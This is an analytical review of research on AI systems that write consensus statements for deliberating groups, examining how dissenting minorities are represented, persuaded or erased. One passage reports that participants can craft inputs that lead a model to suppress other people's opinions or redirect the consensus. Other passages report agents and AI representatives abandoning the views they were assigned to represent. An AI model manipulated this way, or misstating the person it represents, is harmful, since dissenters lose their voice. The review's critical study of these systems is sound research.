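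A model with no special training satisfied everyone in a third of the divided groups, and the full system added only seven to nine points. Many dissenters will apparently tolerate any sensible paragraph on the subject. Each system had two attempts per round, and a round counted as a success if either one satisfied everyone. The success rate of a single statement from the full system must therefore be between 20 and 41 per cent, depending on how often both attempts succeeded.

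Unanimity doesn't show which side, if either, changed its view. The dissenters may have accepted the majority's conclusion, the majority may have accepted theirs, or the statement may not have addressed the disagreement. The researchers' formula leaves out neutral ratings, so some groups counted as unanimous may have included a person who was neutral about the statement.

A looser measure compares the group's split over each statement with its original split over the one-line position statement. By this measure, 65.6 per cent of the main system's statements divided the group less than the position statement had, against 53 to 59 per cent for the baselines. The statement on smoking at home would not have counted as an improvement, since it left the group split three to one, as before. The comparison favours the machine's statements, because a paragraph with reasons and conditions is usually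 easier to accept than a blunt "We should ban smoking in the home".

### Opinions before and after

In the 2024 study, participants rated the position statements before the session and again after all three rounds, about an hour later. Tessler and colleagues summarised each group's ratings as "group agreement", the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and one split three to two scores 20.

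Group agreement rose by an average of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. When one person in a group of five moves to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so these averages equal a net move of roughly one person to the majority every five rounds. This change is modest, but not trivial for a single hour of typing.

The share of unanimous groups rose more sharply, from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first cohort, with similar shifts in the other two. If all the extra unanimous groups had started split four to one, they would account for 6.3 of that cohort's 8.6 points. Most of the convergence would then be lone dissenters joining the other four. But some of these groups may have started with four people on one side and one undecided, in which case nobody abandoned a position. The published averages don't separate the two cases.

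The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that the statements "did not simply flatter the majority", but acknowledge that opinions were more likely to shift towards the majority overall.

Even with this small gap, each minority member may be much more likely to switch than each majority member, because a minority has fewer people. Suppose a group is split four to one, and one person switches whenever a side grows. If the majority grows in 30 per cent of such rounds and the minority in 23 per cent, the lone dissenter has a 30 per cent chance of switching. Each of the other four has a chance of about 6 per cent, so the dissenter is about five times as likely to switch.

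Even that wouldn't prove that dissenters gave in, because errors in the ratings can produce the same pattern. Suppose 80 per cent of people support a policy, nobody changes their mind, and one answer in ten is wrong by chance. Because supporters are the large majority, almost a third of the recorded dissenters are actually supporters who answered wrongly. When everyone answers again, 35 per cent of the recorded dissenters appear to have switched, against 12 per cent of the recorded supporters. An estimate of how often dissenters really changed sides would have to subtract this effect.

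At the end of each round, participants said in 30.1 per cent of cases that their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60.3 per cent that it had not changed. Yet in 66.6 per cent of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. The last two figures total more than 100 per cent, so in at least 26.9 per cent of cases participants said both that their view was unchanged and that the group statement expressed it better than they had.

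This makes sense for someone in the majority, since the machine may have written their opinion more fluently than they could in five minutes. It would be more surprising from a dissenter. The main article doesn't report majority and minority answers separately, although the public dataset should allow that comparison.

### What the control groups rule out

People's answers move during experiments whether or not a machine is involved. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI system before a group discussion, some used a fixed set of materials and some did neither. Opinions shifted by an average of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively, with no significant difference between the three groups. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined two large deliberation events. Participants with extreme opinions became more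 moderate, but so did people in the control group, almost as strongly. The correlation between a person's starting opinion and their later movement towards the middle was 0.564 among those who deliberated and 0.526 among those who did not.

Tessler and colleagues therefore recruited 372 people in 75 groups for comparison. These participants wrote opinions as usual but then read and rated one another's opinions instead of statements from the machine. In these groups, agreement did not change (−0.5 points, standard error 1). The difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant (p = 0.0058).

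The smaller convergence in the comparison groups is the strongest evidence that the statements had some effect. Rating errors and an hour of thinking about an issue should have affected both kinds of group equally. The result also counts against the simplest kind of conformity, in which dissenters move towards the majority just because they know they are outnumbered. A lone dissenter in a comparison group could read the four opposing opinions, while a participant in the main experiment could only guess the numbers from the group statement. If knowing the numbers were enough, the comparison groups should have converged at least as much.

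The two procedures differed in more than mediation. The comparison groups skipped the critique stage, so their members spent less time on each question and never had to respond to a text written on behalf of all of them. An exploratory analysis suggests that the missing critiques don't explain the result. The experiment with human mediators had no critiques either, yet opinions converged in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. Tessler and colleagues infer that the convergence may come from this style of mediation rather than from the machine itself. But those rounds were not a random sample, because a group that likes its mediator's statement may already be close to agreement.

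In a second check, the researchers tested whether people moved towards the majority because most of the statements they read took its side. For each group, they calculated the share of statements that fell on the majority's side of the median opinion, using the same embedding scores as for minority weight. This share did not predict how far people moved towards the majority (b = 0.058, standard error 0.07, p = 0.37).

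Tessler and colleagues conclude that any such movement "was due to the contents of the group statement and not to mere exposure". The test does not establish that the contents were responsible. If they had persuaded people, one might expect texts that favoured the majority to move people further towards it than texts that did not, and the test found no sign of that either. A real relationship would be harder to detect because the embedding scores are a rough measure and the share treats a statement just past the median the same as a strongly one-sided one. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of repetition and does not particularly support persuasion.

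### Persuasion, conformity, fatigue or a fair hearing

A dissenter could end up agreeing for at least four reasons. These lead to different predictions, and nobody has tested most of those predictions on consensus statements.

| Explanation | The dissenter's own opinion | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changes and stays changed | The dissenter can give the reason that changed it, and texts without that reason have less effect |
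| Conformity | Shifts in the survey, then drifts back | The same text has less effect when the dissenter believes that strangers agreed on it |
| Fatigue | Stays the same, but the answers get careless or more agreeable | The effect grows during the session, whichever side the text takes |
| Acceptance of a fair process | Stays the same | The dissenter endorses the text but answers the original question as before |

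Tessler and colleagues favour an explanation close to persuasion. The more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more closely that person's later position followed the initial positions of the rest of the group (b = 0.24, standard error 0.04, in the first cohort). They suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But the shift could instead have led to the endorsement, since a person who has adopted the group's view will naturally like a text that expresses it. An easygoing person might also endorse the statement and move towards the group without finding the text especially convincing.

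Conformity usually needs an audience, and Habermas Machine participants had very little of one because they wrote and voted in private and never met. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues count this as an advantage, because people who don't interact have less reason to say what others want to hear. Still, a dissenter who reads a statement beginning "We believe" learns what the group supposedly thinks, and she knows the researchers hope for common ground. Social psychologists distinguish real changes of mind from compliance, in which people go along outwardly while privately disagreeing. Compliance tends to be immediate and temporary, according to the research review in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. The 2024 study measured positions immediately after the session, when compliance and persuasion would look the same. Asking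 the same people again a month later would help to distinguish them.

The pressure may be greater when people talk to each other. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that groups with a language model as facilitator were far more likely to vote unanimously than groups without one, with odds ratios of 4.11 and 4.75 for two versions of the facilitator. If half of the groups without one had voted unanimously, these ratios would mean that about four in five of the facilitated groups did, although the confidence intervals are wide. The facilitated groups also exchanged nearly 60 per cent more messages about reaching consensus. Such messages might help people notice that they agree, or they might make the last holdout feel awkward about disagreeing, and either could produce a unanimous vote.

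Fatigue explains the convergence poorly. If tired people had ticked boxes at random, fewer groups would have been unanimous, but the number of unanimous groups rose. Tired people may also agree with everything, which would inflate agreement with the group statements. On the position statements, this habit would move groups towards the majority only where most members had initially agreed with the statement, and would shrink the majority where most had opposed it. Comparing these two kinds of group would be a simple test of whether the habit explains the convergence.

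Many participants reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text, which is consistent with their accepting a process they saw as fair. This is the "settled disagreement" that Tessler and colleagues mention, and it may be the most respectful outcome for a minority, since nobody has to pretend to have changed their mind. Acceptance of a fair process probably explains some of the agreement with the statements, but it can't explain why people changed their answers to the original questions.

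Martin, the hardware dealer, may sign the statement because he now thinks that closing the high street is a good idea, or only because he thinks he had his say and lost. In the second case, his signature doesn't mean that he supports the closure, and the council should still expect him to object when the bollards go up.

### The citizens' assembly

The main experiments used people who sign up for online studies. To test a more representative sample, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits citizens' assemblies by lot. The foundation selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online in small groups for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, without the expert testimony that a full assembly would hear.

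All the groups discussed the same nine questions. Dong and colleagues report that these were chosen because earlier participants had rated the topics as important. The machine showed each group four statements at each of the two stages, so a participant read eight attempts to express the group's view on every question. Levels of endorsement were similar to those in the main cohorts, and group agreement rose again.

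Because every group faced the same questions, the researchers could also see whether opinion moved in the same direction across the whole assembly. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions:

| Position statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
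| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but this shift was not statistically significant. The analysis was exploratory, and only the results on prisons and asylum (both p < 0.001) would clearly remain significant after correcting for testing nine questions at once.

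Fewer than half of the participants agreed with the asylum statement at the start, and just over half did at the end. National pride followed the same pattern, though on weaker evidence. The asylum result shows that the procedure can increase support for a view that started without a majority, which we wouldn't expect if the machine only pulled people towards the prevailing view. Dissenters may not have won over their own groups, though, because a position with less than half of the assembly behind it could still have been the majority view in many of the small groups.

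The model may be biased towards certain policies and have moved everyone in that direction. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards "agree" when their statements leaned further towards "agree" than their members' opinions did. They found no significant relationship (b = 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.15), but the estimate is positive and the data are too sparse to exclude a modest effect.

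People may also have become more inclined to agree with statements in general, which would fit the fact that all five shifts went towards agreeing with the position statement. This can't fully explain the results, because Brexit and childcare don't fit the pattern, but the assembly had no comparison group to test whether it contributed. Giving half of the participants a reversed statement, such as "We should not try to reduce the number of people in prison", would separate a change of opinion from a habit of agreeing.

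### Speaking for a dissenter who has something to lose

Participants in DeepMind's studies risked nothing by disagreeing, but juniors in the Korean experiment had reason to think it could affect their pay. Each of the 24 groups had one junior and three seniors, and the researchers told the junior that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. In fact, everyone received the same amount.

Each group spent 20 minutes on each of two business decisions, promoting a team leader and choosing a contractor, which they discussed by chat. The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. One discussion had no AI. In the other, half of the groups had a system based on GPT-4o that posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question about something the majority had overlooked. In the remaining groups, the system also relayed messages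 that the junior sent it privately through a channel only the junior knew about.

The table gives the juniors' average answers on seven-point scales. Higher is better except for marginalisation.

| | No AI | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalisation | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

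With relayed messages, the juniors also rated their influence on the discussion at only 2.42. The seniors' answers barely changed between conditions. Each AI condition had only 12 juniors, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two designs is large and in the same direction on almost every measure.

The private channel made juniors feel less safe, contrary to what the researchers had expected, and their interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior lost nothing when the seniors dismissed a counterargument that the system had invented. But if they dismissed a paraphrase of her own opinion, only she knew it was hers, and she could not defend it without revealing that. She also got no credit if the point was good.

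Practical problems made things worse. Juniors had to compose private messages while following the discussion, then wait for the system's next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on. One junior complained that the paraphrase sounded too formal. The system's stance also shifted as the group's opinion changed, which gave seniors some reason to think it was disagreeing for the sake of it.

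The system's counterarguments helped but changed few minds. One junior said that its dissent made her feel less like the only one who stood out. An earlier study by the same team, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also concluded that such a system helps mainly by making disagreement feel normal, and less through its arguments. The decisions hardly reflected any of this. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports that they matched the seniors' preference in 80 per cent of cases across all the conditions, so even juniors who were more satisfied usually did not get the decision they wanted.

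Group members can scroll past a relayed chat message, but they have to rate, rank and criticise a consensus statement, so if it contains the dissenter's point, they have to deal with it. A statement can also accommodate part of an objection, whereas the Korean groups had to pick one of three options. However, a junior who sends a private message can watch for her own words to appear, while a participant in the Habermas Machine has only the finished text, which may blend her opinion with four others.

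That last difference could spare a dissenter from watching her point fail, or it could leave her wondering whether anyone received it. The main results of the 2024 study don't show which, because they cover agreement, quality and changes of view, but not whether dissenters felt heard. The Korean juniors wrote more when the system spoke for them but felt worse about the discussion, so active participation isn't enough to show that dissenters felt heard. A future study could ask minority members directly whether they felt heard after they read the winning statement, and then ask them to point to the sentence, if there is one, that came from them.

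## Evidence from large groups and simulated participants

In a group of five, a lone dissenter's opinion makes up about a fifth of the text the model reads. If a council asked 1,000 residents about closing the high street, Martin's objection about bags of cement would be roughly a thousandth of the text. Even if 30 other traders made similar points, the model would have to find them among hundreds of opinions about air quality and parking.

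Zhu, Yang and colleagues measured how well language models represent individual opinions at this scale in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, revised 2026). Bakker, the lead author of the 2022 consensus study, is a co-author. Because the models wrote summaries, the results apply only partly to consensus statements.

### The DeliberationBank study

The researchers chose ten questions. Five had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of different-sized samples of these opinions.

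Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how far the summary reflected their perspective (representativeness), how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers call the collected opinions and ratings DeliberationBank.

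To test more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a judge model on 80 per cent of the ratings. The judge, a version of the small language model DeBERTa, takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings that person would give the summary. It works much like the Habermas Machine's reward model.

The researchers then used the judge to compare 18 language models, from GPT-5 down to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. They asked each model for an overall summary, with percentages for any statistics. They did not ask for minority views, so the results show what the models do by default.

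### How minority opinions scored

For the main minority test, the researchers recruited 1,000 new participants for each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The researchers counted everyone who answered "yes" as the minority and compared them with everyone else, including those who were unsure.

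Every model's summaries scored lower on representativeness for minority opinions than for other opinions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people placed themselves in the minority on that topic, which made their views easier for the models to leave out.

Another test covered all ten questions, with 300 opinions on each. This time the researchers identified minority opinions automatically, as those whose embeddings were outliers. The table shows the gaps in both tests.

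| How the researchers identified the minority | Question | Gap on the judge's scale (0 to 1) | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Tariffs | Up to 0.08, depending on the model | Up to 0.64 |
| Self-report | AI in people's lives | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
| Automatic outlier detection | All ten | 0.036 on average | About 0.29 |

The last column follows from how the researchers scaled the ratings. They extended the raters' scale to run from −1 to 7 so that it could also represent the comparisons between summaries, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. One point on the raters' scale therefore equals 0.125 on the judge's scale.

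The largest gap is about what would result if two in three minority members rated the summary one step lower. It is slightly larger than the 0.07 difference between the best and worst of the 18 models in average score across all four qualities. The gap on AI is small. None of these figures shows whether a few opinions disappeared completely or many were slightly less well represented, since either could produce the same average.

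Chance does not explain the automatic result, because randomly chosen opinions had a gap of only 0.001. Zhu and colleagues describe the minority gap as 34 times larger, but a random split should produce a gap close to zero, so the ratio is a poor measure of how serious the problem is.

The gap in the automatic test was similar across models of very different sizes, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040. This gives little reason to expect that greater general ability will close it, though all the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may behave differently.

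### Input size and order

The models' average scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. This average combines all four qualities, so the improvement may come from more informative summaries rather than fairer ones. It does not show whether minorities do worse in larger groups. Comparing the gaps in the two minority tests does not show this either, because the tests differed both in the number of opinions and in how they identified minorities. Researchers could test this by placing the same minority opinions in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000, keeping the minority's share constant where possible.

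According to the study's introduction, the summaries are sensitive to the order of the opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper, cites the study for this claim. But the experiment in the revised version's appendix found no consistent effect of order. When GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, representativeness neither rose nor fell steadily from the start of the list to the end.

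That experiment compared different people's opinions at different positions in the list. To test the effect of order directly, researchers would shuffle the same opinions several times and check whether the dissenter's score changed.

### How far to trust the judge

On new ratings for the original ten questions, the judge's predictions of representativeness had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human ratings. GPT-5 with five examples in its prompt reached 0.37. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the judge's correlation fell to 0.20. Both minority tests used questions from the original ten, where the judge is more accurate.

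The judge is often wrong about individuals. Averaging over hundreds of people largely cancels out its random errors, but not its systematic ones. If the judge gives low scores to opinions that are very short or oddly worded, the scores will show a gap even when the summary represents everyone fairly. This is a particular problem for the automatic test, which selects opinions because their text is unusual. The test might count a rambling joke as a minority opinion and miss a dissenter who used the same vocabulary as the majority.

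Self-reports avoid this problem, but they require people to know what others think. Someone who expects tariffs to do harm may wrongly assume that most Americans disagree. The test would then count a common opinion as a minority one, which would probably make the gap look smaller.

The two methods have different weaknesses but agree on the direction of the gap, which is fairly convincing evidence that it exists. Its size is less certain. Each of the 4,500 raters wrote an opinion and rated a summary, so researchers could check the size without the judge by identifying the raters with minority opinions and comparing their ratings with those of the other raters.

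### Whether a rare opinion should get equal space

Even a perfectly measured gap would not settle how much space a minority should get. If 950 of 1,000 residents support closing the high street and 50 oppose it, proportional representation would give the opponents a twentieth of the text, or ten words in a 200-word summary. That is enough to mention that some traders object, but not to explain why.

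*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes a different standard, Equal Coverage, which accounts for repetition among the texts in a large collection. If 600 supporters all mention clean air, one sentence can cover them, but if the 50 opponents have five separate reasons, covering them may take five sentences. A summary that covers each person's opinion equally well may therefore give the opponents much more than a twentieth of the space.

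The DeliberationBank gap implies a similar standard. Because it averages over people, it reaches zero only when the summary represents the typical minority member as well as it represents everyone else, however small the minority is. This is a sensible aim for the reasons people give, since the council needs to know about the cement whether one trader mentions it or 50 do. For their conclusions, equal space could mislead, because two paragraphs of the same length might suggest that the town is evenly split.

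A summary can avoid much of this conflict by giving the numbers, as in "Five per cent opposed the closure, mainly because customers could not carry heavy goods." It still has to leave something out, because a summary of 1,000 unique remarks cannot give each one its own sentence.

Training may also reduce unequal coverage. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) tuned models on pairs of summaries chosen to teach fairness. They report fairer summaries than strong alternative methods produced, with no loss of quality. They aimed for fairness within each summary and across the collection, since a model might favour one side in some summaries and the other side in others.

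### From a summary to a consensus statement

A summary should report that people disagree, whereas a consensus statement proposes something they might all endorse. If the residents disagree about closing the street but all want a new bus route, a consensus statement might reasonably recommend only the bus route. Neither side would find its view of the closure in the text, so both might rate it low on representativeness. Leaving out the closure might be the only way to reach agreement, though it would be a serious omission in a summary.

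The difficulty of finding minority reasons in a large body of text does apply to consensus statements. A model has to find Martin's objection before it can accommodate it. If models underrepresent such objections when they only have to describe what people wrote, they will probably not do better when they also have to write something most people will like.

The size of the gap may differ for consensus statements, because writing one can involve further steps. The Habermas Machine uses predicted votes and a critique round, either of which could help or harm a minority, and the DeliberationBank models had neither. The prompt also matters. When Low and colleagues had a model write a consensus statement in a single step, their baseline prompt asked for a position that the majority would actively endorse. A model can follow this instruction without mentioning dissenters.

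Some contributions to a large consultation may also be insincere. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reports in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that participants can write inputs that lead a model to suppress other people's opinions or redirect the consensus.

### Groups of language models

Recruiting hundreds of people for every experiment is expensive, so researchers often use language models in their place. For example, Blair and Larson scored statements with personal models, and Chooi and colleagues generated preferences for personas. These simulations can test minority protection only if simulated dissenters give in about as often as real ones.

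Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each group, Shao created a matching group of language-model agents and gave each agent the answer that one participant had chosen before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle without seeing what the humans had said.

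Of the 45 human groups in which every participant spoke, 51 per cent ended with everyone giving the same answer. The matching agent groups did so 85 per cent of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96 per cent of the time in reasoning mode.

Across all 100 groups, the difference looks much larger, because only 24 per cent of the human groups count as agreeing. But about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the records keep their earlier answers, which often prevents a group from counting as unanimous. Shao decided to focus on the 45 groups after seeing the results, which weakens the comparison somewhat. But another comparison, using the answers people actually submitted, gave almost the same gaps as before, at 34 and 44 percentage points.

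Finding the right answer does not fully explain why the agents agreed. In one version of the puzzle, Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "birch". The reasoning-mode groups still agreed 99 per cent of the time, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Most agents also abandoned the views they were supposed to represent. Only 35 per cent in chat mode and 17 per cent in reasoning mode kept their assigned answer to the end. Telling agents to stay in role reduced unanimity in chat mode from 99 to 82 per cent, but reminding them of their original answers at every turn did not reduce it further.

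Shao repeated the procedure with five groups of students, 20 people in all, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question without a right answer. The agents changed their assigned opinions less readily than the students did, the opposite of the earlier error. This comparison is too small to establish a pattern, but consensus statements usually deal with questions of this kind. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulation by assuming that it always overstates agreement by a fixed amount.

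Replacing only some of the participants with AI agents can also distort the result. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that humans in mixed groups changed their behaviour more than the agents did, so with enough agents, agreement moved towards the agents' starting position. More persistent agents lowered the level of consensus by 9.6 per cent but had much more influence on what the group agreed on.

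### Which opinions simulations leave out

Simulated groups can lose minority views before any discussion begins. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prompted GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models to answer survey questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration as Americans with particular demographic profiles. The models' answers varied less than real survey answers and underrepresented minority opinions within each demographic group.

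The researchers suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for matching what a user is likely to believe. Suppose that a share *p* of a group holds one of two opinions and the model gives that opinion with probability *q*. The chance that it matches a randomly chosen member is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

When a group is split between two opinions, a model is most likely to match a random member if it always gives the more common one. In a group split 80 to 20, a model that gave each opinion in its true proportion would match a random member 68 per cent of the time. A model that always gave the majority's opinion would match 80 per cent of the time, but a group simulated with it would contain no dissenters.

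The argument applies only where training rewards single matches. A language model's initial training rewards it for giving each possible continuation its true probability, which should favour keeping the 80–20 split. The argument is more plausible for the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, when people often rate individual answers.

Simulated opinions may also lean towards particular institutions. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and compared real comments with feedback that language models wrote on the same proposals. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched what people had said. For most models, the feedback overlapped most with the claims of government commenters (up to 68 per cent) and least with those of labour unions (as low as 26 per cent). Prompting the models to adopt personas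 did not remove this imbalance.

The models' output also contained less evidence and fewer arguments from personal experience. These are often the most useful parts of a minority's contribution. For example, a council can guess that some shopkeepers will oppose a closure, but it may not have thought about customers carrying cement to a bus stop.

### AI representatives

An AI representative deliberates on behalf of a particular person, so a dissenter loses their say if it gets their view wrong. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes agents trained to write participants' critiques of draft consensus statements. According to Low and colleagues, a representative in this work is faithful if the group reaches the same result as it would have if the person had taken part directly.

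That standard is weak for a minority. If four neighbours would outvote Martin whatever he wrote, an agent could misstate his objection, or write nothing, and still pass the test because the outcome would be the same. A stricter test would also compare the agent's critique with the one Martin would have written.

On Low and colleagues' platform, Habermolt, an agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a text file, and later uses the file to write opinions on other topics without asking the user. These opinions were more similar to one another (0.745 on average) than opinions based on an interview about the topic itself (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

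The comparison included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and the users who gave those interviews may have differed from the others. But agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions either. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's default position on a topic may be replacing the information the agent has about its user.

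Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have read what their agent wrote. Correcting an agent's memory affects only future opinions, so earlier misstatements stay in the deliberations unless the user edits each one. A dissenter whose agent has written the majority's opinion therefore counts as a supporter, and no selection rule can detect the mistake.

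More specific data may help. In a Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero describes, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the 2022 programmes of the two main presidential candidates. Language models trained on these choices predicted people's other choices better than a rule based on everyone supporting whatever their side proposes. The models could therefore identify some of the issues on which people disagree with their own side, which a short profile might miss.

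*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) surveys people on how important it is that an agent changes its mind only when the person it represents would. This requirement is essential for dissenters, because an agent that compromises too readily gives up their position without their permission.

### Testing protection on simulated dissenters

Suppose a developer tests a new consensus system on a simulated Martin. If the simulation accepts a statement that the real Martin would reject, the system will look better at resolving disagreement than it is. If it objects more than he would, a good compromise may look like a failure.

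The simulation may also make textual inclusion look easier than it is. A language model asked to write a shopkeeper's objection will probably choose a common one, such as lost trade. A similar model writing the consensus statement might mention lost trade whatever opinions it was given. The system would then appear to include the dissenter's reason, although it might omit a less common reason, such as the cement, when a real dissenter raised it.

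Simulated participants also almost always speak. In Shao's experiment, 0.2 per cent of the agents stayed silent, compared with 20 per cent of the people. A test in which every dissenter writes a clear objection cannot show how a system treats people who say little or struggle to explain themselves.

Simulations are still useful for finding faults cheaply, such as a voting rule that fails even when everyone's preferences are known. Before using simulations to measure how well minority positions are protected, researchers should check the simulated predictions against real minority members' ratings, separately from the majority's. In the divided groups of the 2024 study, 29 per cent of members were in the minority on average, so a simulation that was right about every majority member and wrong about every dissenter would still be 71 per cent accurate.

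## Whether one agreed text is the right output

Suppose a machine-generated statement accurately describes Martin's objection to closing the high street and gives him an exemption for heavy deliveries, and all five residents at least "somewhat agree" with it. Some critics would still object because the council receives a text that begins with "we" and doesn't show that one of the five opposes the closure.

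### What "we" attributes to a dissenter

Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone might pass off an agreed text as unanimous and act on it. That can happen only if a reader assumes that every member of the group holds the stated view and someone relies on that assumption.

An ordinary vote gives the losing side some protection that a joint statement doesn't, because it leaves a record of their opposition. If the residents had voted four to one, the minutes would show that Martin opposed the closure, and he could cite them when the council claimed that local people supported it. He would still have lost, but no one would have attributed the majority's view to him.

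Mentioning Martin's objection doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. A statement might say, "Some of our traders worry about heavy goods, but we think cleaner air matters more." Martin is one of the "we", so the sentence implies that he weighed his customers' cement against cleaner air and chose the air. A statement that left out the trade-off would at least not misreport his view of it.

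Good writing probably adds to the danger, because a fluent text with reasons and conditions looks like the work of people who talked until they agreed. This is a guess about readers, but researchers could test it by showing outsiders the winning statements from divided groups, asking them to estimate how many members agreed with each one, and comparing the estimates with the members' actual ratings.

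In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra also worries that participants may be less inclined to question the machine's statements because they tended to see them as more neutral than a human mediator's. That would leave only an "illusion of consensus". He asks whether people judge identical words differently when a machine wrote them, which an experimenter could test by changing only the author's label. Sætra has no data on either point, and machine authorship could instead make people dismiss a statement, as when the Korean seniors ignored objections because an AI had posted them.

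### Agreement in Habermas's theory

Palomo Hernández thinks the machine's designers misread Habermas as predicting that ideal deliberation ends in agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". He asks participants to aim for agreement by offering reasons that could convince the others and staying open to theirs. If Martin and his neighbours argued in good faith, they could therefore deliberate perfectly well and still finish as far apart as they began.

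Whatever the participants write, the machine returns a statement drafted as their common view. Palomo Hernández concludes that this design makes agreement necessary rather than possible. He overstates this a little, because participants can still rate the statement badly. In the 2022 evaluation, nearly 60 per cent of the divided rounds produced no statement that everyone accepted. But the ratings stayed in the researchers' data, so someone who read only the statement would not know that some participants had not accepted it.

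He also argues that a democratic public sphere requires fallibility and reflexivity. Fallibility means that people can always reopen a result, however long they deliberated. Reflexivity means that they can challenge anything, including the question and the procedure. Both matter most to the people who lost. Martin may think the council should have asked how to reduce through traffic, and he can write this in his critique, but the machine will still answer the question about closure.

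The questions in the experiments show how political choices can enter a design unnoticed. One example question that the researchers gave their question-writing model was whether it would be good "to further increase taxes for corporations", and Palomo Hernández points out that "further" can imply that these taxes have already risen a lot. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda, but the participants in these experiments had no control over theirs. Palomo Hernández concedes, though, that this is a fault of the experiments more than of the machine, since a group could bring its own question.

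His more basic objection is to the standard of fairness built into the machine. Picking the text with the best scores treats people's preferences as given, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they ought to prefer. Changing the selection rule would not answer this objection, since maximin and ranked voting use the same predicted preferences. He thinks the designers gained speed by cutting out the stage at which people defend their opinions to one another.

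He goes too far in claiming that changes of opinion under the machine cannot come from an exchange of arguments, only from its "imposition of a potential agreement". A neighbour's reason can reach Martin through the group statement, and Martin can answer it in his critique. The exchange is limited because Martin doesn't know who gave the reason and can't question them, but "imposition" is a strong word for a text he is free to rate poorly.

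Volpe also judges the machine by Habermas's theory, but he is more hopeful because he accepts that AI can benefit deliberation. He raises questions about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity, and the idea of rationality implicit in a consensus generator. He thinks these questions are also practical, because they concern how AI will relate to people's practical autonomy, roughly their capacity to decide for themselves how to act.

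*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Habermas's discourse ethics as holding that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. The reward model instead predicts whether Martin will like a text, and he might like it for its friendly tone. High predicted approval from all five residents is therefore weak evidence that the closure would meet Habermas's standard.

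### How the machine's authors reply

One reply is Tessler and colleagues' idea of a settled disagreement, in which a dissenter endorses the statement without coming to believe it. This does little to help the council, because "We would close the street" reads the same whether five people believe it or four believe it and one has accepted defeat. If the statement records a settled disagreement, it ought to include a sentence to that effect.

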